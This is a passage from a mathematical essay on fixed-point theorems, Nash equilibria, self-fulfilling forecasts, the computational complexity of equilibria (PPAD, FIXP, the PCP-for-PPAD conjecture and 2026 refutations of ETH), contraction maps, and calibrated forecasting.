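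The jumping function of the first section, which is 1 below 1/2 and 0 from 1/2 upwards, shows how the conditions produce a fixed point. Its values just below 1/2 are all 1, so a closed graph requires Φ(1/2) to contain 1 as well as 0. The set {0, 1} still gives no fixed point, because it does not contain 1/2, but it is not convex. Convexity requires Φ(1/2) to contain everything between 0 and 1, including 1/2, which is therefore a fixed point. In the crossing game, Φ(1/2) contains these intermediate values because the second driver is indifferent at 1/2.

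Kakutani's proof for a simplex takes less than a page:

1. Divide the simplex into small simplices. For each vertex v, choose any point of Φ(v) as its image, and extend the choice linearly across each small simplex. The result is a continuous function, and by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point.
2. The fixed point lies in some small simplex, so it is a weighted average of the vertices of that simplex. Since the function is linear there, the fixed point is also the average of the chosen images, with the same weights.
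3. Repeat this with finer and finer subdivisions. By compactness, we can pick a subsequence along which the fixed points converge to a point x, and the weights and the chosen images converge too. The vertices also converge to x, because the small simplices shrink.
4. Since the graph is closed, the limits of the images all belong to Φ(x). Since x is a weighted average of them and Φ(x) is convex, x belongs to Φ(x).

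For the jumping function with its gap filled in, we can take a grid with spacing 0.01 and choose 0 as the image of 0.5. The linear extension then falls from 1 to 0 between 0.49 and 0.5, and meets the diagonal at about 0.495. This crossing point is the average of 0.49 and 0.5, weighted by the probabilities of the random choice between them in the first section. On finer grids the crossing moves towards 1/2.

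So the weights in step 2 form a local expected fixed point. Klee had to assume small jumps to get a single approximate fixed point from such a distribution, but Kakutani gets an exact one, however large the jumps, because Φ(x) contains every average of its own points.

For other compact convex sets, Kakutani puts the set inside a simplex and uses a continuous function that moves points outside the set into it. Von Neumann's lemma follows by applying the theorem to the map Φ that sends a pair (x, y) to all pairs (x′, y′) for which (x′, y) is in W and (x, y′) is in V. A pair that belongs to its own image is in both V and W.

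### Nash's two proofs

Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure actions, meaning actions chosen without randomising. From each of the four combinations of pure actions, one player wants to switch, and best replies cycle through all four. Fixed point theorems for convex sets don't apply, because four separate points are not a convex set.

Mixed strategies fill in the space between these points and so make the set convex. They also bring chance into these proofs for the first time, because each point in the set is now a list of probabilities. Nash's fixed point is an exact fixed point in this set. A randomised fixed point is a probability distribution over such points, which adds a second layer of chance.

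Mixing also makes the sets of best replies convex. A player's average payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, so a mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. In his 1950 proof, Nash mapped each combination of strategies to the set of combinations in which every player's strategy is a best reply to it. These sets are nonempty and convex, and the map's graph is closed because payoffs vary continuously, so by Kakutani's theorem some combination belongs to its own set and is therefore an equilibrium.

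In a zero-sum game, the existence of an equilibrium gives the minimax theorem again. If x* and y* are an equilibrium, the first player can secure u(x*, y*) by playing x*, and the second can hold the first to the same amount by playing y*, so the maximin and minimax values are equal. In 1954 Lionel McKenzie also used Kakutani's theorem to show that there are prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once.

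The 1951 proof needs only Brouwer's theorem. Nash built a continuous function that shifts each player's probabilities towards actions that would do better. Let s be a combination of mixed strategies, let sᵢ(a) be the probability that player i gives to action a, and let pᵢ(s) be player i's average payoff. Let pᵢₐ(s) be what player i would get by always playing a while the others keep to s. The gain from switching to a is

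gᵢₐ(s) = max(0, pᵢₐ(s) − pᵢ(s)),

and the new probability of a is

s′ᵢ(a) = (sᵢ(a) + gᵢₐ(s)) / (1 + the sum of player i's gains over all actions).

The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In matching pennies, suppose both players start by playing heads with probability 3/4. The first player's average payoff is 1/4. Always playing heads would give 1/2, a gain of 1/4, and always playing tails would give −1/2, so its gain is 0. The first player's probability of heads therefore rises to (3/4 + 1/4)/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. The second player's average payoff is −1/4, and always playing tails would give 1/2, a gain of 3/4. The second player's probability of heads falls to (3/4)/(1 + 3/4) = 3/7, or about 0.43. If both probabilities are 1/2, every action gives 0, so all gains are 0 and the function leaves the point unchanged.

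The fixed points are exactly the equilibria. In an equilibrium no action does better than the player's current strategy, so all the gains are 0 and s′ = s. Conversely, suppose s′ = s and take any player. That player's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the actions in use, so at least one action in use has a payoff no higher than the average, and its gain is 0. The function therefore divides its probability by 1 plus the sum of the player's gains. The probability is positive and does not change, so the sum must be 0. Then no action does better than the current strategy, and neither does any mixed strategy, because its payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions.

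Nash used the same function to prove that every symmetric game, such as one in which all players have the same actions and the same payoffs, has a symmetric equilibrium. In a symmetric game, the function sends symmetric combinations to symmetric combinations. These combinations form a convex set, so he could apply Brouwer's theorem to that set.

Applying the function repeatedly need not lead to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the players' probabilities of heads are 0.51 and 0.5, one application changes them to 0.51 and about 0.49. Near the equilibrium, each application multiplies the distance from it by about 1.4, and the point spirals outward.

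### From an approximate fixed point to an approximate equilibrium

Nash also solved a simplified poker game for three players. In its only equilibrium, the first player opens the betting on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308. This number is irrational, so the equilibrium probabilities cannot all be written as ratios of whole numbers.

An approximate equilibrium is often enough. Call a combination of mixed strategies a δ-equilibrium if no player can gain more than δ by deviating alone. To find one we can smooth out the jumps in the best replies. Suppose all payoffs are between −1 and 1. Against the others' strategies in s, give each action a the weight

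max(0, pᵢₐ(s) + δ − the best payoff available),

and divide the weights by their sum. The resulting strategies b(s) vary continuously with s, and they use only actions whose payoff is within δ of the best. In matching pennies with δ = 0.1, the first player's reply rises from never playing heads to always playing heads as the second player's probability of heads goes from 0.475 to 0.525. The exact best reply makes the whole change at 0.5.

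Suppose that s is an ε-fixed point of b, meaning that for each player the absolute differences between the probabilities in s and in b(s) sum to at most ε. Since every payoff is between −1 and 1, a player loses at most ε by playing the strategy in s instead of the one in b(s), which is itself within δ of the best. So s is a (δ + ε)-equilibrium. Sperner's method can find such an s, but as δ shrinks, b becomes steeper and the method needs a finer grid. Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria*, use Sperner's lemma to prove Brouwer's theorem and then Nash's.

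An approximate equilibrium, like an approximate fixed point, can be far from any exact one. If a player has two actions and gets 0.001 for the first and 0 for the second, whatever the other players do, then always choosing the second lowers the player's payoff by only 0.001. That choice can be part of an approximate equilibrium, but in every exact equilibrium the player always chooses the first.

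### Forecasts that people react to

In his 1928 thesis, Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people react to a public forecast and can make it false. Two papers published in 1954 used Brouwer's theorem to answer him. Herbert Simon's paper was about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* was about prices.

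*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out the second argument. Let P be the published forecast of a price and R(P) the price that results after suppliers react to it. If R is continuous and bounded, some forecast P satisfies R(P) = P, and that forecast comes true. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that public prediction is not much harder than private prediction, in which the forecaster keeps the result secret.

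For an election example, suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a poll. Some voters like to back the winner, so each extra point in a published forecast adds 0.2 points to the result:

R(P) = 52 + 0.2(P − 50).

If the pollster publishes 52, the candidate gets 52.4. The forecast that comes true solves P = 42 + 0.2P, which gives P = 52.5. The pollster could also find it by publishing a forecast, observing the result, and publishing that result next time. This method does not always work. Suppose that near a self-fulfilling price of 10, each extra unit in the forecast lowers the actual price by 1.5, because suppliers produce more. A forecast of 11 then leads to a price of 8.5, a forecast of 8.5 leads to 12.25, and the errors keep growing.

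A correct forecast still exists when a bandwagon response jumps, because the response is still nondecreasing. If the candidate gets 48% when the forecast is below 50 and 53% otherwise, the forecasts 48 and 53 both come true, and the pollster's choice between them decides the election. A downward jump can rule out a correct forecast. Suppose the candidate's supporters stay at home if the forecast is above 50, so that the candidate gets 48%, and turn out otherwise, so that the candidate gets 52%. No forecast comes true, and every forecast other than 50 predicts the wrong winner. The most accurate forecast is 50, which is wrong by 2 points, half the size of the jump.

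Palacio-Vera points out that even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster must know the whole function R to find it, including how far people will believe the forecast. In his model, some people do what they expect others to do and some do the opposite. If everyone does what they expect others to do and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even though no correct private forecast was possible. The existence result also has limits in richer models of the economy. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of many markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

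Simon's paper drew criticism from philosophers and mathematicians, partly because of what it implied about social science. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* reports that opponents of the unity of science had used self-defeating forecasts to argue that social science differs fundamentally from physics. In 1982 the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's use of continuous variables. He also denied that a purely mathematical argument can establish facts, even facts about what is possible, and thought the proof unnecessary because pollsters had already published forecasts that came true. Simon replied to Aubert and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). A year later the cosmologist John Barrow repeated the objection about continuous variables in a letter to a newspaper, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply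 cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

Strictly speaking, the objection is correct, because votes come in whole numbers. But if the response is gradual, an approximate version of the conclusion still holds, and its proof doesn't need Brouwer's theorem. Suppose there are N voters, the forecast is a whole number of votes from 0 to N, and raising it by one vote changes the result by at most k votes. The result minus the forecast is at least 0 when the forecast is 0 and at most 0 when it is N. So there are two consecutive forecasts where this difference is at least 0 for the first and at most 0 for the second. The difference changes by at most k + 1 between them, so one of the two forecasts is wrong by at most (k + 1)/2 votes. If k is 10, the error is at most five votes, even with millions of voters.

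If the only possible forecasts are "she will win" and "she will lose", no comparable result holds, because voters may falsify whichever one the pollster publishes. So the approximate result depends on how sharply people react. Aubert's second objection has some force, because how sharply they react is an empirical question that mathematics cannot settle.

Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues introduced the modern version of this problem, *performative prediction*, in 2020 to study forecasts that change what they predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) drops the assumption that the response is continuous and lets the forecaster randomise. The forecaster makes a series of forecasts with an algorithm that keeps certain average errors small against any sequence of outcomes, then uses one of the past forecasting rules at random. After n rounds, the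 average errors are of order 1/√n.

In the example where supporters stay at home, a forecaster can publish 49.9 half the time and 50.1 the other half. The results are 52 and 48 respectively, so forecasts and results both average 50. Each forecast is about 2 points wrong, but a test that treats nearby forecasts alike cannot detect the error. The guarantees for the concrete algorithms Perdomo uses cover tests of this kind, which vary continuously with the forecast.

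Perdomo also shows that a forecast can pass such tests without being good. Suppose an event is certain if its forecast probability is above 1/2, impossible if it is below 1/2, and has probability 1/2 if the forecast is exactly 1/2. A forecaster who always says 1/2 is perfectly calibrated, and no other forecast would have had a smaller average squared error on the same outcomes. But a forecast of 0 or 1 would have been self-fulfilling every time, and 1/2 leads to the largest squared error of any forecast.

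## 1967 to 2026: how hard fixed points are to compute

A proof that a fixed point exists doesn't show how long it takes to find one. In 1967 the American economist Herbert Scarf, who wanted to calculate equilibrium prices, not just prove that they exist, published a general method for finding a point that a continuous function barely moves. In the worst case, the number of steps his method takes grows exponentially with the dimension, and the same is true of any method that relies only on evaluating the function. Finding Nash equilibria seems to be similarly hard, but there are fast algorithms for finding equilibria of two-player zero-sum games and fixed points of many functions that shrink distances.

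### Scarf's walk

Scarf's method is a walk through Sperner's doors. A walk that enters the subdivided triangle through an outside door may lead back outside, so he needed a starting point from which this cannot happen. One way to create one is to place a new vertex beyond the side between corners 1 and 2, label it 1, and join it to every vertex on that side. The new outer edge at corner 1 has labels 1 and 1, and the one at corner 2 has labels 1 and 2, so the edge at corner 2 is the only outside door. A walk that starts there cannot leave again, so it must end in a triangle with all three labels. This must be one of the original triangles, because the side between corners 1 and 2 has no vertex labelled 3, and so none of the new triangles has all three labels.

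Instead of small triangles, Scarf used sets of points that he called primitive sets. He took the idea of the walk from Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson, who had used a similar walk in 1964 to find equilibria of two-player games.

Dividing each side into 1,000 parts gives a million small triangles in two dimensions and 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ small simplices in ten dimensions. Sperner's lemma does not prevent the walk from passing through a large share of them.

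### How many evaluations any method needs

In 1989 Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis studied how many times a method must evaluate f to approximate a fixed point if it can learn about f only through evaluations. In one dimension, very few evaluations are enough. We evaluate f at the midpoint of the interval, keep the half in which f(x) − x changes sign, and repeat. Starting from [0, 1], ten evaluations locate a fixed point within an interval of length less than 0.001.

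No such halving works in higher dimensions. Suppose f pushes almost every point of a cube in the same direction, towards one corner. That corner would be the fixed point, except that a thin tube starts there and winds through the cube. Inside the tube, f pushes points along it, and the only fixed point is at the far end. Evaluating f outside the tube shows only that the tube does not pass through that point. A cube in d dimensions has room for a tube whose length is exponential in d, so a method must either follow the tube all the way or hit its end by luck.

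Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved that the number of evaluations can grow exponentially with both the dimension d and the number of digits of accuracy. Anagnostides and colleagues credit this work and a later paper by Aviad Rubinstein with a stronger result. The number is exponential in d even for randomised methods, and even if the accuracy and the limit on how fast f varies stay fixed as d grows.

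This argument assumes that an algorithm can learn about f only by evaluating it at chosen points. Someone looking for a Nash equilibrium has the whole payoff table and could exploit its structure, so proving that equilibria are hard to compute requires a different argument.

### PPAD

In 1994 Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD using a problem called End-of-Line. The vertices of its graph are all the strings of n bits. Two small circuits describe the graph by computing a possible successor S(v) and a possible predecessor P(v) for each vertex v. There is an arrow from u to v if S(u) = v and P(v) = u, so each vertex has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. The all-zero string has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find another vertex with exactly one arrow, in or out.

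Such a vertex must exist, for the same reason that a walk through Sperner's rooms must end. Checking a proposed vertex takes about four runs of the circuits. But if n is 100, there are about 10³⁰ vertices, and no known method of finding the right kind is much faster than searching through them.

Sperner's rooms form a graph of this kind. The labels in a single room determine the direction of its arrows, because a walk that enters through a door with the end labelled 1 on its left also leaves with a 1 on its left. PPAD stands for "polynomial parity argument, directed".

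A problem belongs to PPAD if it reduces to End-of-Line in polynomial time, meaning that the time the translation takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. It is *PPAD-complete* if End-of-Line also reduces to it, so that a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for the other. PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness, but finding an equilibrium of a game is probably not NP-complete. An NP-hardness proof would turn each logical formula into a game. Every game has an equilibrium, and any equilibrium of this one would be a short proof of whether the formula has a solution. Most researchers doubt that every unsolvable formula has a short proof that it is unsolvable.

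### Games that do arithmetic

In 2005 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou began a series of papers that reduce End-of-Line to finding an approximate Nash equilibrium. The path in the graph becomes a tube in a cube, as in the 1989 argument, and the two circuits give a formula for f. The formula consists of simple operations, or *gates*, such as adding or comparing two numbers. If we connect the formula's outputs to its inputs, the gates form loops, and values that satisfy every gate at once are a fixed point. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng named such a system a *generalised circuit*.

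We still have to build gates from players. Each number between 0 and 1 in the circuit becomes the probability that some player chooses action 1 instead of action 0. For an addition gate with inputs x and y and output z, we add a helper who chooses "up" or "down". The helper's average payoff is x + y for up and z for down. The player for z wants to play 1 when the helper plays up, and 0 when the helper plays down.

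Suppose x = 0.3 and y = 0.4. If z were below 0.7, the helper would play up, so the output player would always play 1 and z would be 1. If z were above 0.7, the helper would play down and z would be 0. Both are contradictions, so in equilibrium z = 0.7 and the helper mixes evenly. In general, the gate computes x + y, capped at 1. In an approximate equilibrium, it does so with a small error.

This gives a game with thousands of players. To reduce the number, one player can choose for all the players that represent numbers in the circuit, and another for all the helpers. In the addition gate, the helper's payoff depends only on numbers and the output player's depends only on the helper, so neither of the two plays against themselves. They also play a high-stakes version of matching pennies over which gate to attend to, which forces each to spread probability almost evenly over the gates. Chen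 and Deng proved in 2005 that two players are enough. Approximate equilibrium also reduces to End-of-Line, so the problem is PPAD-complete.

The proof covers approximate equilibria in which the permitted gain from deviating shrinks like a power of 1/n, where n is the number of actions, but not those in which it is a constant such as 0.01. With m gates, a player puts about 1/m of their probability on each gate, so a player who gets one gate completely wrong loses only about 1/m.

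### Exact fixed points and FIXP

A two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. With three players, as in Nash's poker game, the only equilibrium may have irrational probabilities, which can't be written exactly in finitely many bits. In 2007 Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced FIXP, the class of problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a function computed by a circuit that adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and takes maxima and minima. They proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is complete for this class. If the circuit can multiply and divide only by constants, FIXP shrinks to PPAD.

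Shimizu (2026), in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*, proves FIXP-completeness for generalised circuits even when their only nonlinear gate computes 1/(1 + τx), for any fixed positive rational τ. With τ = 1, a gate that takes its own output as input must satisfy x = 1/(1 + x), so its value is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Shimizu uses these gates to show that computing exact equilibria is FIXP-complete in three models of online advertising auctions. In one model, each advertiser enters all the auctions with a probability that keeps its average spending within budget, and otherwise enters none.

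In practice a program can output only an approximation. A point that f barely moves may be far from any true fixed point, and finding a point near a true fixed point seems to be much harder than finding one that f barely moves. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that getting even within a constant distance of an exact equilibrium in a three-player game is at least as hard as deciding which of two sums of square roots is larger, a problem not then known to be even in NP.

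The function f(x) = x + h(x) + c from the discussion of Brouwer's objection shows why it can be hard to locate a fixed point, even roughly. Its fixed point is near 2/3 or near 1/3, depending on the sign of c. A circuit that starts with 1/2 and squares it 100 times produces a number with about 10³⁰ zeros after the binary point. If c is the difference between two numbers produced this way, finding a point within 0.1 of the fixed point also determines which number is larger. Finding a point that f barely moves doesn't require this comparison, since 1/2 works for either sign of c.

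### Constant accuracy

In 2003, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta gave an upper limit on the time needed to find an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a constant ε by changing strategy. Their result covers games with two players, n actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. They start from an exact equilibrium, draw a random sample of about (log n)/ε² actions from each player's strategy, and let each player mix evenly over the sample. A sample of this size is large enough for every action to earn almost the same against it as before. Some approximate equilibrium therefore consists of two short lists of actions, and a computer can try all such pairs of lists in time of order n^(log n), for fixed ε. If n is 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, for a search over all subsets of actions. If this problem were PPAD-complete,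 every problem in PPAD would have an algorithm about this fast.

Rubinstein proved in 2015 that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in games with many players is PPAD-hard even for a small constant accuracy, and even if each player has two actions and interacts with only three others. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) showed that the 2003 algorithm for two players is close to the best possible, assuming *ETH for PPAD*. This assumption says that solving End-of-Line takes time 2ⁿ, up to a factor of a power of log n in the exponent, where n is the size of the two circuits.

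Polynomial-time algorithms guarantee a permitted gain of about 0.31 for two players and about 0.5 for three, and the guarantee rises towards 1 as the number of players grows. Every combination of strategies meets a guarantee of 1, so these algorithms guarantee almost nothing in games with many players. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is unavoidable under ETH for PPAD, because for any constant below 1, some fixed number of players makes that permitted gain hard to achieve.

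The proof starts from a game G in which finding an approximate equilibrium is hard even at a small constant accuracy, and builds a larger game H. Each player of H submits a sequence of t combinations of actions from G. In each of t rounds, a filter reduces the total weight of the remaining sequences to a fixed fraction q of what it was, keeping those whose combinations do best against the rest. A player gets 1 if their sequence survives every round and 0 otherwise, so the average payoff is at most qᵗ. If no round yields an approximate equilibrium of G, the sequence that does best in each round almost always survives, and any player could switch to it and get a payoff close to 1. In an approximate equilibrium of H, no player can gain that much by switching, so at least one round must yield an approximate equilibrium of G.

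The exact error tolerance at which generalised circuits become easy to solve is now known. An ε-solution gives each variable a value between 0 and 1 so that every gate is correct to within ε. At ε = 1/2 the problem is trivial, because setting every variable to 1/2 satisfies every gate. Rubinstein showed that the problem is PPAD-hard for some tiny constant ε, and Argyrios Deligkas and three co-authors extended this to every constant below 1/10. In October 2026, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos proved in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* that the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time from 1/6 upwards.

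Both constants come from a simpler problem called Pure-Circuit, in which each variable is 0, 1 or undecided. The undecided value is necessary because no choice of 0s and 1s satisfies three NOT gates in a loop, just as the jumping function has no fixed point. A gate called PURIFY makes it harder to leave everything undecided. It copies a 0 or 1 to both its outputs, and if its input is undecided, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. A generalised circuit can imitate PURIFY by comparing a number with two thresholds, because a comparison is unreliable only near its threshold and the number cannot be near both. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos's version works as long as ε is below 1/6.

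Their algorithm for ε = 1/6 starts with nothing decided and narrows down each gate's output as more is known about its inputs. Once the inputs of a comparison gate force its output, the algorithm fixes that output, and the proof shows that later steps never force the opposite one. Larger values of ε need separate treatment, because a solution for one ε can fail for a larger one. For example, a NOT gate with input 0.18 can have any output when ε = 1/6, because 0.18 is too large to count as a 0. When ε = 0.2, the same input counts as a 0, so the output must be at least 0.8.

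### The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

When a two-player game only has to be solved to constant accuracy, the players can ignore a constant fraction of the gates. This suggested a stronger statement about circuits, and in 2016 Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that for some positive constants ε and δ, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates to within ε. This is called the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, after the PCP theorem of 1992, by which it is NP-hard to tell a satisfiable formula from one in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses.

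They hoped to use the conjecture to settle two-player games, but Rubinstein managed without it. Other researchers have since used it to show that approximate equilibria are hard to find in some repeated games and markets, though those results might also be provable without it. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) addresses this possibility for markets in which buyers spend fixed budgets on divisible goods and each accepts a bundle worth at least 1 − δ times the best they could afford. With δ = 1/2, there is a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an equilibrium. For a broad class of these markets, the paper proves that the problem is PPAD-hard for some constant δ if and only if the conjecture is true, so a direct proof of that hardness would also prove the conjecture.

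The fraction δ cannot be large, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show how to satisfy any fraction below 4/5 of the gates in polynomial time, to any constant accuracy. They delete up to a quarter of the variables that depend on two others, which breaks the circuit's long loops into small pieces, and solve each piece by exhaustive search. If the circuit has too many two-input gates for this to work well, setting almost every variable to 0 satisfies enough gates.

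On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture by one of its models, *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: a quasilinear reduction*. "Quasilinear" means that the hard circuits are only slightly larger than the End-of-Line problems they encode, so if End-of-Line takes exponential time, the circuit problem takes nearly exponential time. The proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released that day. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that only some of them have versions checked by computer in the language Lean. Two weeks later Anagnostides and colleagues still listed the conjecture as an assumption of one of their theorems, because human experts had not yet checked the proof.

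### The exponential time hypothesis

Later that month another result seemed to threaten the hardness results for constant accuracy. The exponential time hypothesis, or ETH, is the assumption that 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses contain at most three variables each, takes time 2^(cn) for n variables and some constant c above 0. Many lower bounds rest on it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes it. Both run in time

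2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed with an elementary proof of 18 pages, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The new algorithms apply to End-of-Line as well. The condition that a string is not all zeros and has exactly one arrow translates into a 3SAT formula whose length is proportional to the size of the two circuits. So for every constant c > 0, End-of-Line can be solved in less than 2^(cn) time. But ETH for PPAD allows the exponent to be smaller than n by any fixed power of log n, and the new algorithms reduce it by less than a factor of √log n. Deng and colleagues also conclude that the refutations do not contradict ETH for PPAD. Rubinstein's lower bound therefore still depends on an open hypothesis.

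Brunner and colleagues propose to replace ETH with a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990, which says that 3SAT cannot be solved in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε above 0. An algorithm that broke this hypothesis would also refute ETH for PPAD, because the same translation would turn it into a fast enough algorithm for End-of-Line. The algorithms of October 2026 are far too slow to break it, and they have no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

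### Functions that shrink distances

The tube in the 1989 argument depends on neighbouring points moving in quite different directions. This cannot happen in a *contraction*, which multiplies the distance between any two points by at most 1 − γ, for some γ above 0. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction f has exactly one fixed point, and that repeatedly applying f converges to it. If γ is 0.1, a hundred applications reduce the distance to the fixed point by a factor of nearly 40,000. If γ is 2⁻⁵⁰, a hundred applications may barely reduce it. Some important problems lead to values this small, such as simple stochastic games, in which two players move a token around a graph with some random steps.

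The known results depend on how we measure distance. The ℓₚ distance between x and y is the p-th root of the sum of |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ, which for p = 2 is the ordinary distance. Researchers have had a polynomial-time algorithm for p = 2 and any γ since 1993. For other p they found algorithms that need few evaluations, in contrast to the 1989 bound, but choosing the next point to evaluate took far too long. In July 2026, *Polynomial-time computation of ℓ_p-contraction fixed points for even p* (Daskalakis, Farina and Zhang, 2026) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for every even p.

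Their algorithm looks for a probability distribution instead of a point. If x is drawn from this distribution, then for every point z, applying f to x must not reduce the expected p-th power of its distance to z. When z is the fixed point, f moves every other point strictly closer to z. So the only distribution that meets the requirement always chooses the fixed point.

We can view the search as a zero-sum game in which one side chooses the distribution and the other chooses z. The algorithm gives the second side extra options that make its set of choices convex without changing the solution. For even p, the p-th power of a distance is a polynomial in the coordinates, so about p numbers per dimension describe each choice, which keeps the search small. The algorithm repeatedly proposes a choice for the second side and finds a point x that defeats it, until a mixture of these points solves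 the game.

For a contraction, a bound on how far f moves a point also bounds the point's distance from the fixed point, so the algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues can find either kind of approximation. It also covers the case γ = 0, in which f never increases distances, by mixing f with a slight pull towards a chosen point. In that case, it finds only points that f barely moves. When distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, which is the limit of ℓₚ as p grows, no method can get near a fixed point of every function that never increases distances with finitely many evaluations.

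Simple stochastic games lead to contractions in exactly this limiting distance, where a polynomial-time algorithm is still missing.

### Why zero-sum games are easier

Linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games, and since 1979, when Leonid Khachiyan published the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, this has meant that they are easy in theory as well as in practice. To see why the method stops there, we can add up what both players could gain by deviating from mixed strategies x and y. The total is

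(best payoff against y) + (best payoff against x) − u₁(x, y) − u₂(x, y),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two players' average payoffs. It is never negative, and it is 0 exactly at the Nash equilibria. In a zero-sum game the last two terms cancel. Each of the others is the largest of several linear functions, and a linear program can minimise such a sum. In other games the last two terms multiply the players' probabilities together, and finding a point where the total is 0 is PPAD-complete.

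With three players, the zero-sum condition no longer makes equilibria easier to compute. We can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a bystander who has a single action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. This doesn't change the equilibria of the original game.

The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the joint distribution over action profiles, so they contain no such products. Linear programming can therefore find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, with any number of players, if the game's payoff table is small enough to write out. This does not hold for every game with larger strategy sets.

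## 1982 to 2026: why calibrated forecasts need randomness

Someone who knows every player's payoffs can find a correlated equilibrium by linear programming. Players who know only their own payoffs can also reach one if they make calibrated forecasts of each other's actions and play best replies to those forecasts. No deterministic forecasting method can guarantee calibration, but in the 1990s Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who draws each forecast at random can guarantee it. Sergiu Hart soon found a proof that needs only the minimax theorem.

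### Counting the error

Suppose a forecaster has used three values over 20 days:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Forecast × days | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

If the forecaster announces p on n(p) days, and m(p) of them are rainy, the *gap* at p is m(p) − p·n(p), the number of rainy days minus the number that the forecast implied. The *total calibration error* is the sum of the absolute values of the gaps over all p, which is 3 here. Dividing by the number of days gives the calibration error defined in the first section, here 3/20 = 0.15.

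Gaps at different forecast values do not cancel, but a gap can shrink later. If the next ten days with a 20% forecast are all dry, the gap at 20% falls from 2 to 0.

### Why a deterministic forecaster fails

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, studied forecasters who start with one probability distribution over all possible sequences of weather and make every forecast by updating it on the weather so far. He proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. This troubled him, because real forecasters are rarely calibrated. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature she considers tomorrow's maximum equally likely to fall above or below, and over many years the maximum is above it on 80% of days. Her distribution gave such a record a probability of almost zero, yet correcting her next forecast for the past errors would contradict that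 distribution. The conflict would disappear if some distribution were calibrated for every sequence of weather. Dawid doubted that one exists but did not rule it out.

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled this out in one page. He set the probability of rain to x + 1/2 when the forecast x is at most 1/2, and to 1 − x otherwise. On the days with forecast x, the frequency of rain approaches this probability, which never equals x, so the forecaster is wrong at every value they use often. The error can be small, though. Oakes's function has no fixed point, but it sends 0.501 to 0.499, so a forecaster who always announces 0.501 has a calibration error of about 0.002.

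Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* credits the impossibility result to both Oakes and Dawid, and gives a version that rules out even approximate calibration. In this version, an opponent, the *rainmaker*, controls the weather and, as in the first section, makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast below 50% is too low by more than 1/2, and every other forecast is too high by at least 1/2, so the calibration error is at least 1/2 whatever the forecaster does.

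If the method is deterministic, the rainmaker can do this without reacting to the forecasts, by working them all out in advance and writing down the whole sequence of weather before the first day. Dawid mentions a forecaster who, after r rainy days out of n, announces (r + 1)/(n + 2). The first forecast is 1/2, so the rainmaker makes the day dry. The second is 1/3, so it rains, which brings the forecast back to 1/2, and the third day is dry. The fourth forecast is 2/5, and it rains again. Dry and rainy days alternate forever, and the forecasts approach 1/2, which is the true frequency of rain. But every day with a forecast of exactly 1/2 is dry and every other day is rainy, so the calibration error approaches 1/2. Pooling nearby forecasts would give almost no error here, and deterministic forecasters can pass tests that pool forecasts in this way.

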